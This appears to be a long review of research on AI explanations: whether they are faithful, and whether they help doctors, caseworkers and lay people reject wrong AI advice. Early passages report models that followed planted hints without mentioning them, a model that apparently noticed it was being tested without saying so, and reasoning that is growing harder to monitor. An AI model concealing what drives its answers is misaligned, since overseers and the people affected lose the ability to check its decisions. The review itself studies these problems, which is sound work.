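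The same problem appears in medicine. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues gave GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Without a hint, the models answered 86% to 92% correctly. When the researchers added a hint naming a wrong option as correct, the models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, and the other two models' almost never did. A referral letter that says "probably cancer" could have the same effect, and the doctor might then mistake the model's agreement for an independent opinion.

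Afolabi and colleagues also removed from each question, one at a time, the details the model's explanation had relied on. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer, which they interpret as a sign that the explanations were often unfaithful. This is weaker evidence than the hints provide, because exam questions often describe several signs of the same disease. A model could use all of them and still give the same answer when one is missing, just as the claimant with a job and no admission is still refused when only one of those facts changes.

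Tests with planted hints prove that an explanation can omit something that decided the answer, but they do not show how often this happens with ordinary files.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Anthropic and other developers are trying to find out what a model computes without relying on what it writes. In the *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey explains that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on understanding neural networks completely, but now favours work that can improve safety within about 18 months. Complete understanding has proved difficult. Translating internal activity into text is proving feasible, and Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on tools that do this, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

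One reason for the change is that written reasoning may be getting less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has likewise found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The high rates Young found in some models therefore do not mean the problem will disappear as models improve.

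*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to translate a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers it produces as it works, into ordinary language. One copy of the model turns an activation into a description, and another copy reconstructs the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the two copies when the reconstruction closely matches the original. A close match means that the description carried information about the activation.

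The description may contain false statements, because the training does not explicitly reward faithfulness. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 with this method, the descriptions suggested that the model sometimes detected that it was being tested but did not say so, and the researchers corroborated their findings with independent methods. A benefits authority would also need independent corroboration, since the description is itself an AI explanation. It would also need access to the model's activations, which companies that sell closed models do not normally give their customers.

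### Whether machines face a double standard

People also misreport their reasons. In an experiment Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have affected them. This closely resembles Turpin and colleagues' result with option (A). Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that critics hold AI to an unrealistically high standard of transparency because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are.

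This is a good objection to demanding a complete account of a system's inner workings before an authority may use it. It is less persuasive against testing, because the law does not automatically accept people's stated reasons either. The US Supreme Court used internal documents to reject the official reason for the census question. Researchers have also tested human decision-makers by changing one factor. In a 2004 American study, employers received similar CVs under different names, and those with white-sounding names got about 50% more calls.

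Such tests are harder to run on people, because a caseworker cannot decide the same claim a thousand times without remembering it. A tester can usually reset an AI system and run it again with one fact changed. Testing the system this way holds its explanations to the same standard of honesty as a caseworker's, but with better evidence. The objection is strongest when the caseworker has adopted a model's rationale as her own reason for refusing a claim, because it then matters less whether the text describes how the model reached its output.

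### Faithful accounts of bad decisions

Tools for explaining AI systems by default explain "the model, not the world", as *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) puts it. An explanation can therefore be faithful to a system that decides badly, and valuable because it lets people see the fault. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues described an earlier project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One of its systems, made up of readable rules, had learned that asthma *lowers* the risk. The pattern in the data was real, because doctors had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that followed the rule and sent such patients home would have endangered them. The researchers caught the error because they could read the rule, and any doctor could see that it was dangerous.

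A faithful explanation can also make a sound decision look mistaken. Blood-oxygen readings fall with lung disease but also at high altitude, so a good system would use a clinic's altitude to correct the reading. An accurate list of factors would then include altitude, and a claimant might reasonably take this for a mistake, since altitude by itself does not indicate whether a patient is ill. *Feature salience* notes that attribution methods systematically give weight to inputs of this kind, and that common measures of faithfulness score them higher for doing so.

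Faithfulness may not help at all in the case of the man with the shadow on his lung. Suppose the heat map is brightest on the shadow's ragged edge. A tester confirms that the map is faithful by showing that blurring the edge cuts the system's estimated chance of cancer from 80% to 20%, while blurring the rest of the lung changes nothing. A ragged edge is a sign of cancer, but some scars have one too, and this shadow is a scar. The system is wrong even though the explanation is accurate and the system relied on a medically sound sign.

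## Measuring whether explanations help people reject wrong advice

When a heat map faithfully explains a wrong reading, the doctor still needs to reject the system's advice. Researchers test whether explanations help people do this by showing them cases with AI advice, some of it right and some of it wrong. Some participants also see an explanation, and the researchers compare how often each group follows the advice. Some trials have included doctors, but most participants have been students or people paid to do small online jobs.

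### Why trust and accuracy can mislead

The simplest method is to ask people how far they trust the system, but this measures an attitude, while over-reliance is a behaviour. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people may also rely on a system to save time or effort.

Explanations can make people more confident without making them more accurate. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, had 27 students answer a set of visual puzzles, each three times. The students were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale when they saw the explanation.

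Average accuracy can mislead too. In a yes-or-no task, it depends on three numbers:

accuracy = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *b*)

Here *p* is the share of advice that is right, *a* is the share of right advice that people accept, and *b* is the share of wrong advice that they accept. When most advice is right, greater compliance tends to raise accuracy, as with the doctor who followed more readings because of a heat map.

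In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. People who saw only the advice judged 61.8% of the cars correctly. Another group also saw the system's separate verdicts on the photographs and the technical details, with written explanations, and judged 66.9% correctly. The additional information seems to have helped, but this group accepted more of both the right advice (77.4%, compared with 67.8%) and the wrong advice (64.6%, compared with 56.2%). If people had behaved the same way with a system that was right only 25% of the time, the additional information would have lowered their accuracy from 49.8% to 45.9%.

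Researchers therefore need to report *a* and *b* separately. An explanation helps people reject wrong advice if it lowers *b*, and it helps them tell right advice from wrong if it widens the gap between *a* and *b*. Reporting varies among experiments chosen because they measured appropriate reliance. Of the 22 that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed, 13 reported over-reliance and 8 reported under-reliance, though some of the others used related measures.

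### How the design affects the result

In these experiments, the AI has to be wrong often enough for its errors to matter. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that earlier experiments had mostly used systems that were much more accurate than the participants. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time, so they would have done better by always following its advice.

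Many researchers now choose cases that the AI often gets wrong. This makes over-reliance easier to measure but makes the experiment less like ordinary work. Participants who notice that the AI is wrong half the time may become warier than a caseworker whose system gets 92 of every 100 claims right.

Researchers also choose whether participants answer by themselves before they see the advice, as they did in 20 of the 22 experiments in the review. Asking first helps because participants who agree with the AI may have reached the same answer alone. In the example of the 100 scans, the doctor reading alone already agreed with the system on 75, so her agreement on those does not show that she followed it. The 25 scans on which they disagreed are the informative ones, and the system was right on 10 of them and wrong on 15.

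Suppose that after seeing the system's output, she changes her mind on 8 of the 10 and on 9 of the 15. Her *relative AI reliance*, the share of her own mistakes that she corrects when the AI is right, is 80%. Her *relative self-reliance*, the share of her correct answers that she keeps when the AI is wrong, is 6 of 15, or 40%. A good explanation would raise at least one of these figures without lowering the other.

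Experiments that ask for a person's own judgment before showing the AI's advice may underestimate how much people would rely on the AI at work. A caseworker who opens a file with the score already on the screen may never form her own opinion.

Incentives matter because participants who gain nothing by being right may not read the explanations. Bansal and colleagues paid a bonus to people who got more than 90% of their answers right. Their AI was right 84% of the time on the tasks with this bonus, so nobody could earn it just by copying its answers.

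But people at work may have other incentives. In the loan experiment in *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), participants decided whether to approve real $10,000 loans with the help of an AI system that predicted defaults. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they sought the predictions but avoided the explanations, which could reveal that the system penalised women or non-white borrowers. An official with a daily quota of claims might avoid explanations simply because they take time to read.

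The result also depends on whether participants can check the advice. Someone who can solve the problem herself has little need for an explanation, but without that ability she may have to judge the AI by how convincing it sounds. A caseworker is somewhere in between, because she can read the physiotherapist's report but cannot watch the claimant walk to the shop.

### An experiment with exam problems

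Palod and colleagues chose problems that participants would struggle to check. They showed high school graduates difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged whether eight answers by the language model DeepSeek-R1 were correct. Four of the eight were wrong. Participants earned $3, plus 25 cents for each correct judgement.

The study had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the problem and DeepSeek-R1's answer. The other four also saw, respectively, the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of that trace, a one-sided explanation that argued for the answer, and arguments for and against it. A different model wrote the one-sided explanations and the arguments for and against after DeepSeek-R1 had answered.

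The paper reports each group's accuracy and its *recall*, which here means the share of right answers that people accepted, or *a*. These two figures are enough to work out *b*. Because half the answers were right, *p* is ½ and the formula for accuracy becomes:

accuracy = ½ × *a* + ½ × (1 − *b*), so *b* = 1 + *a* − 2 × accuracy

The group that saw only the answers had a recall of 60.9% and an accuracy of 53.8%. It therefore accepted 100 + 60.9 − 107.6 = 53.3% of the wrong answers. The same calculation for the other groups gives the third column of this table:

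| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (percentage points) | Accuracy | "False trust" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9% | 53.3% | 7.6 | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 64.6% | 52.2% | 12.4 | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 75.0% | 58.4% | 16.6 | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55.2% | 20.8 | 60.4% | 41.9% |
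| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 60.4% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues also report the acceptance rates directly. These differ from the table by at most 1.4 points, which does not affect the overall pattern.

The last column shows the paper's main measure, "false trust", which is the share of *accepted* answers that were wrong. Giving no explanation was the worst option by this measure, even though people who saw a one-sided explanation accepted more wrong answers than people who saw none. Suppose each group judged 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. With no explanation, people would accept about 61 right answers and 53 wrong ones, so about 47% of accepted answers would be wrong. With a one-sided explanation, they would accept 75 right answers and 58 wrong ones, so about 44% would be wrong. False trust falls because people accept about 14 more right answers but only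 five more wrong ones.

One-sided explanations therefore look harmful when measured by how many wrong answers people accept, but helpful when measured by accuracy or false trust. An authority worried about adopting wrong refusals should use the first measure, because correctly refusing other claimants does not help a claimant it wrongly refuses.

Palod and colleagues' figures do not fully support their conclusion that only the arguments for and against improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Every kind of explanation widened the gap between right and wrong answers accepted, and the full reasoning trace widened it just as much as the arguments for and against did. They also write that only the arguments for and against led people both to accept more right answers and to reject more wrong ones than with no explanation, but the group that saw summaries also did both,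 by smaller margins.

The differences may also be due to chance. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so two groups would have to differ by roughly 14 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The largest difference in the table's column for wrong answers is 11.5 points, and the paper's main text reports no significance tests. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether any of the explanations changed how many wrong answers people accepted. Acceptance of right answers was 14 to 15 points higher with reasoning traces and one-sided explanations, which is stronger but still inconclusive evidence of an effect.

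Participants who said they knew the solution judged 80.0% of the AI's answers correctly when they saw only the answer. Those who said they could not solve the problem judged 46.7% correctly with only the answer and 58.9% with a reasoning trace. These subgroups are small, but the results suggest that a trace may be more useful to someone who would otherwise be guessing.

Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They found 83.0% of the one-sided explanations helpful, which a different model had written afterwards, but only 56.5% of the reasoning traces. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. The paper's figures imply that about 56% of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, compared with about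 45% of those with helpful traces. An unhelpful trace was thus a weak sign that the answer was wrong, and participants were more likely to reject those answers.

### Experiments in which explanations increased compliance

Researchers had noticed this tendency before language models became common. Bansal and colleagues ran experiments with 1,626 people, who judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or answered logic questions from the American Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The researchers chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and other groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted either the words that LIME identified as most influential for the AI's answer or a short phrase that one of the researchers had picked as convincing support for that answer.

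On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw the words that LIME highlighted were right 88% of the time. Working with the AI helped, but the explanation did not improve accuracy further. For the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects largely cancelled out.

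The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, explaining its answer improved people's accuracy by about 5%. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes on these reviews for themselves, and may have learned to rely on it less.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found that explanations from language models had a similar effect. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions and answers from a fictional chatbot, with or without supporting details and clickable sources. The details made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources made people rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones, though they increased reliance on right answers by less than the details did. People who saw details or sources were also more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question,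 which might have exposed an error.

Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself than when it had no explanation. The contradictions occurred naturally, in three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, so another feature of those three questions might explain the result. Still, the result is plausible because a reader can spot a contradiction without knowing the right answer. A consistent explanation for a wrong answer doesn't give the reader that clue.

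In the used-car experiment, written explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People rejected 40.0% of wrong advice without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the explanations described how the system had reached its advice but gave people no new evidence about the car. The same could happen in a benefits office if a rationale restates the file in more persuasive language.

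Agreement between the system's separate verdicts had a clearer effect. When people could see that the verdict on the photographs matched the verdict on the technical details, they rejected only 25.0% of the wrong advice, compared with 37.5% when the verdicts were hidden. Matching verdicts did not make the advice more likely to be right, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that it was right 75% of the time either way. The verdicts also came from the same model, so they were not independent. A caseworker could likewise trust wrong advice if a system showed her that the claimant's medical records and work history both supported a refusal.

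In the experiment whose task was most like an official's work, 228 experienced evaluators screened real submissions at MIT Solve, which runs a competition for projects with a social purpose. Some worked alone, some saw a language model's recommendations, and some saw the same recommendations with written explanations. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) described the experiment in an early paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, and Wright (2026) reports the later results in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*.

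The recommendations alone improved the evaluators' decisions, as judged against an independent expert panel's. Adding explanations made evaluators follow the recommendations more often but did not improve their decisions further. Evaluators became especially likely to follow advice to reject a project, so they rejected more projects that the panel would have kept. If caseworkers reacted the same way, written rationales would lead them to refuse more valid claims.

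### Experiments in which explanations helped

Cohen and colleagues got a much better result with LSAT questions. They gave 80 students ten questions each, along with ChatGPT-5's answers, six of which were right and four wrong. The students earned 10 shekels for each correct answer. Twenty students saw only the AI's answers, and another 20 also saw its explanations.

Explanations raised students' agreement with the AI's right answers from 62.5% to 89.2%. They also raised *recovery*, which means rejecting a wrong answer and then choosing the right one, from 27.5% (22 of 80 wrong answers) to 47.5% (38 of 80). Recovery is a stricter measure than rejection in a yes-or-no task, because a student who rejects the AI's answer but picks another wrong option does not count. Overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%, above the AI's own 60%.

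One possible reason for the difference is the content of the explanations. The researchers had asked ChatGPT-5 to comment briefly on *every* answer option and how it related to the question, so students could read about the correct option even when the AI had chosen another. Most explanations in the other experiments supported only the AI's answer, and readers who doubted it had to find an alternative themselves.

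Explanations that cover more than one option may still not help people reject wrong advice. Bansal and colleagues also used LSAT questions, and people who saw arguments for the AI's two most likely answers did no better than people who saw only its confidence. The researchers had written a supporting argument for each option in the same style, so a wrong option could look as good as the right one. ChatGPT-5 had to describe how each option related to the question, and it may have described the right option accurately even when it chose the wrong one.

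The students could also check each comment against the text, because an LSAT question contains all the information needed to answer it. A used-car buyer, by contrast, cannot find out from a listing what experts think the car is worth. In Cohen and colleagues' separate experiment with visual puzzles, students who saw written explanations recovered from only 16.2% of the AI's errors, the lowest rate of any group with AI help, though the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The researchers suggest a related reason for the different results on the puzzles: it is hard to turn a verbal explanation back into shapes and positions.

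The LSAT result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. Every student saw the same ten questions, so the recovery figure depends on only four AI errors. The paper also reports identical test statistics for accuracy and recovery, so at least one is probably wrong. A better test would use the same model and many more questions, and vary only whether the explanation covers one option or all of them.

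Explanations may also help when the reader has information that the AI lacks. In a second experiment in *Preference for Explainable AI*, explanations improved decisions when they complemented participants' private information, although participants undervalued them. Suppose the doctor has read in the man's history that he had tuberculosis, which can leave ragged scars, but the system has no record of it. If the heat map is brightest on the ragged edge, she can infer that the system may have mistaken an old scar for cancer. The map would be much less useful to a doctor who had not read his history.

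The loan experiment also shows that people sometimes use an explanation to reject advice because its basis is improper. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised non-white or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override its recommendation, even though following it would have made the lender more money. An authority needs its caseworkers to notice improper factors, because they can make even an accurate decision unlawful. A test that measured only whether the advice correctly predicted repayment would count these overrides as mistakes rather than as a benefit of the explanations.

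### How explanations affect the losing party

These experiments concern people who use AI advice to make decisions. The person who receives the decision also reads the explanation and has to decide whether to challenge the decision. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine an unfavourable court decision made with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation, according to ResponseSource's November 2026 press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*.

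Both kinds of explanation increased trust. On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 to 4.22. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 without an explanation to 4.46 when people were told how the AI worked, and to 4.33 when they were told how it had reached its recommendation. Most of the effect on trust was associated with people feeling that the court had shown them respect. This supports the view that reasons matter to people even when they lose.

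The press release does not say whether the researchers varied the correctness of the court's decision. If they did not, the results cannot show whether explanations discouraged hopeless appeals or justified ones. Participants who read how the AI worked were less inclined to appeal, even though they had learned nothing about whether the court was right in their own case. Participants were also imagining a court case, and people who face a real loss may behave differently.

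Explanations that discourage all appeals equally undermine one purpose of giving reasons, which is to let people challenge mistakes. Suppose 20 of every 100 decisions against a party are wrong, and half of the losing parties appeal, whether or not the decision was right. Ten wrong decisions then reach a higher court. If explanations reduce the appeal rate to 40% for right and wrong decisions alike, only eight do. The higher court would receive ten fewer appeals in total and might take this as a sign that the lower court's decisions had improved.

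## Experiments on AI explanations in medicine

Doctors know more about the cases they judge than most participants in the experiments described so far, so they may be better at noticing when an AI system is wrong. Researchers have mostly tested this by giving participants vignettes, which are short descriptions of patients, often with an image, and asking them to choose a diagnosis or treatment.

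### Earlier experiments

A 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in the medical journal *JAMA* tested whether explanations help clinicians notice that a model is biased. The researchers asked 457 hospital clinicians in the United States why patients had suddenly developed breathing failure. The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. A standard AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when a heat map of the X-ray was included as an explanation. The researchers also deliberately biased other models, including one that rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. The biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without a heat map and by 9.1 points with one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The heat maps from the biased models highlighted parts of the X-ray that had nothing to do with the disease, but this did not clearly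 help clinicians to discount the advice.

Two experiments from 2024 used chest X-rays. Prinster and colleagues tested 220 physicians. After correct advice, the physicians were right 92.8% of the time if the AI marked the relevant region and 85.3% if it showed a comparison image instead. After wrong advice, they were right 23.6% and 26.1% of the time, respectively. Kayser and colleagues tested 85 health professionals and found that written explanations led to significant over-reliance on the AI. Adding a heat map reduced it.

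Other studies had more encouraging results, partly because they measured different outcomes. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda et al., 2024) found that explanations raised dermatologists' trust in an AI system and their confidence in their own diagnoses. In a systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, 23 of the 34 studies that measured how explanations affected decisions reported a positive effect. Only six studies measured safety, of which two found that explanations improved it and two found that they worsened it.

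### Medical students choosing drugs

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, tested 257 medical students in Wuhan, China. Each student read 15 short cases and had to pick the right drug from five. The advice came from GPT-4o, a language model that correctly answered 73.4% of the questions in the researchers' test bank. On their own, the students had scored 61.7% on similar questions.

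For each case, students divided 100 percentage points among the five drugs according to how likely they thought each was to be right. They then saw the advice, half of them with an explanation by GPT-4o, and divided the points again. Accuracy in this experiment means the share of points on the right drug, and students earned more for higher accuracy.

When the AI was right, students who saw only the advice put 87.4% of their points on the right drug, and those who also saw an explanation put 93.7% there. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 14.3% and 9.4%. Explanations therefore added 6.3 points when the advice was right and cost 4.9 points when it was wrong. Weighting these by how often the AI was right gives the average effect:

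net gain = 0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 = 4.6 − 1.3 = 3.3 points

If both effects stayed the same, the gain would disappear for a system that was right about 44% of the time, and explanations from a worse system would do more harm than good. Even with explanations, students scored slightly below the 73.4% they would have scored by putting every point on the AI's recommendation.

Explanations of wrong advice mainly harmed students who had chosen the right drug before they saw the advice. These students kept 35.7% of their points on the right drug when they saw no explanation, but only 21.3% when they saw one. This matters for hospitals that rely on doctors to catch the AI's mistakes, because doctors can usually do so only when their own judgement is right. Explanations of right advice most helped students who had started with the wrong drug. They ended with 88.4% of their points on the right drug,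 compared with 74.6% without an explanation.

Khanna and colleagues also estimated how accurate each student seemed to think the AI was. Suppose a student gives a drug 30 points, sees the AI recommend it, and then gives it 85. If she followed the rules of probability exactly, this change would mean she thought the AI was right about 77% of the time. By this measure, students who saw explanations treated the AI as 88.2% accurate when it was right and 79.2% accurate when it was wrong. Students who saw only the advice also overrated the AI, at 83.9% and 75.8%, and explanations increased the overrating.

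According to the paper, this happens because a language model writes equally convincing explanations for right and wrong answers, while readers take a convincing explanation as a sign that the answer is right. The results fit this account, but the paper's mathematical model assumes that the explanations are equally convincing. Kim and colleagues' experiment with factual questions suggests that this assumption does not always hold, since some explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves.

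### Whether showing probabilities helped

Half of the students in each group saw one recommended drug, and the others saw the AI's top two choices with a probability for each, such as 70% for atorvastatin and 30% for fenofibrate. Explanations of wrong advice lowered performance by 6.6 points when students saw probabilities and by 3.1 points when they saw a single recommendation, although one might expect probabilities to make students more cautious about a convincing explanation.

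This is not a reason for hospitals to hide the probabilities, because students who saw both probabilities and explanations put 11.6% of their points on the right drug when the AI was wrong, compared with 7.3% for those who saw a single recommendation and an explanation. The AI's second choice was presumably sometimes the right drug, so students who saw the probabilities would have had some reason to keep points on it, and therefore more points to lose when an explanation favoured the first choice. The two losses also differ by only 3.5 points, and judging by the paper's standard errors, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

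The AI's stated probabilities were almost no use to students deciding which advice to reject. The AI was right 74.4% of the time on the half of the cases where it was most confident, compared with 73.4% overall.

The paper's dollar figures need more caution than its percentages. The researchers value explanations for all doctors at $1.82 billion a year, based on 500 million AI-assisted diagnoses, a gain of 3.3 points and a cost of $11,000 per error, but multiplying these gives about $181 billion, a hundred times as much. The calculation also treats points on the right drug as errors avoided. The researchers claim $2.59 billion for their preferred policy of showing explanations only to less competent doctors, but this figure applies a gain measured only among the less accurate half of the students to all 500 million diagnoses.

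### Lay people and family doctors judging skin conditions

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared people with very different amounts of medical knowledge. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account by the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, gives the same main results.

In one experiment, 623 lay people judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten photographs and wrong about two. Everyone saw its prediction and its confidence. One group saw nothing else, and the others also saw a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from the language model GPT-4V.

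The researchers told GPT-4V which diagnosis another AI had predicted and asked it to explain why, so it wrote in support of the wrong diagnoses as well as the right ones. The table shows how each kind of help changed people's accuracy compared with judging without AI.

| What people saw | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
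| Prediction and heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Prediction and similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Prediction and written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations produced the highest average accuracy but also the largest drop in accuracy when the AI was wrong. Compared with the prediction alone, they raised accuracy by a further 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by a further 6.5 points when it was wrong. If those effects held for other systems, written explanations would improve average accuracy only where the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. Either difference could be due to chance when tested separately. The evidence is stronger that written explanations widened the gap between accuracy with right advice and accuracy with wrong advice, as one would expect if they made people follow the AI more often regardless of whether it was right.

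The explanations seldom described features that were not there, and more often cited ambiguous ones. In one case, the AI had labelled an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that one half did not match the other. A lay person can see in the photograph that the mole is irregular and may take this as confirmation. She would need to know how often harmless moles look like that to realise that the irregularity proves little.

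Average accuracy also does not show which mistakes the AI prevented. Nearly all of the improvement came from harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11.1 points, while accuracy on melanomas hardly changed. The AI prevented some false alarms but did not clearly help people find more cancers, which would matter more to someone deciding whether to see a doctor.

### How far the physicians resisted wrong advice

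In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task. They looked at 12 photographs of skin diseases and typed their three most likely diagnoses for each. The AI was right on about 79% of cases. Without it, the physicians' first choice was right 11.5% of the time, and AI assistance raised this by 21.5 percentage points.

Wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whatever explanation came with it. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians relied on their training and resisted the AI's errors. They may be right, but the test was weak because the physicians had few correct diagnoses for wrong advice to change. Each physician saw two or three wrong predictions, and only about half gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. If that half did as well on these cases as on the others, they initially got only about 20 of them right. Accuracy also doesn't fall when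 a physician switches from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's wrong diagnosis, even though the physician has followed the AI's error.

The physicians also resisted much of the AI's correct advice. With its help, their first choice was right about 33% of the time, far less often than the AI's. They did much better when all three of their diagnoses counted, with accuracy rising from 16.1% to nearly 60%, so many seem to have added the AI's answer to their list without putting it first. This caution is reasonable if the physician plans to investigate further, but the study cannot show whether it reflected good judgement or a general reluctance to trust the AI.

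Written explanations did not make the physicians more accurate than the prediction alone did. Their first choices improved by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 points with a written explanation, though this difference could be due to chance. One apparent benefit of the explanations was that physicians' confidence tracked their accuracy more closely, with a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 among physicians working without AI. A doctor whose confidence matches her accuracy can better decide when to refer a patient to a specialist.

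Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. Comparing physicians with these students is a fairer way to study expertise than comparing physicians with lay people who had an easier task. They called a participant "deferential" if she was right only on cases where the AI was right. After they allowed for other differences, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students. However, this measure also counts people who rejected the AI's wrong answer but could not find the right one. Physicians may look less deferential partly because they know more skin diseases.

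### Seeing the AI's answer first

In both experiments, about half of the participants judged each photograph before seeing the AI's prediction. The rest saw the prediction first, then reconsidered their answer with it hidden. Among physicians given written explanations, the share who counted as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the prediction first. Among lay people, the increase averaged 8.4 percentage points and could be due to chance.

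The result for physicians is plausible but rests on few people. With 153 physicians in eight groups, each group had about 19, so a 19-point difference amounts to three or four physicians. The order also made no clear difference to final accuracy in either experiment. People who saw the AI's answer first may have followed more of its right answers as well as more of its wrong ones.

Khanna and colleagues' results show that answering first is not enough protection against wrong advice. All of their students recorded an opinion before seeing any advice, yet those who had been right still lost much of their confidence after reading an explanation for a wrong answer. A doctor who answers first can compare her answer with the AI's, but she still has to decide which one to believe.

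### Radiologists and step-by-step explanations

The most favourable result for explanations comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They recruited 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and one or two CT or MRI scans, typing in their answer rather than choosing from a list.

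One group of radiologists worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4 output in one of three formats: a short answer with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a brief comment on each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the short answer. Neither the short answer nor the list significantly improved accuracy compared with working without AI.

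GPT-4 answered each case separately in each format, and its accuracy also differed between them. It was right on 16 of the 20 cases (80%) when it reasoned step by step and on 15 (75%) when it gave a short answer. That one extra right answer could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points if the radiologists followed it.

Spitzer and colleagues checked this in two ways. The step-by-step group still did better when they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations were correct. But when they kept only the cases on which every format was equally right or wrong, step-by-step explanations had no significant benefit. On those cases, radiologists who saw the list were right 95.8% of the time, and those who saw step-by-step reasoning were right 94.0% of the time. The second check leaves out some of the cases where AI help made the most difference, so it does not prove that the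 format was useless.

The next table shows how often the radiologists' diagnoses matched GPT-4's. Where there are two figures, the first is for cases where the explanation's content was correct and the second is for cases where it was not.

| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Followed right diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 90.1% / 81.2% | 25.0% / 30.6% |
| List of five | 65% for the diagnosis listed first | 87.7% / 75.0% | 63.3% / 80.0% |
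| Step-by-step | 80% | 90.8% / 94.0% | 30.4% (all had incorrect explanations) |

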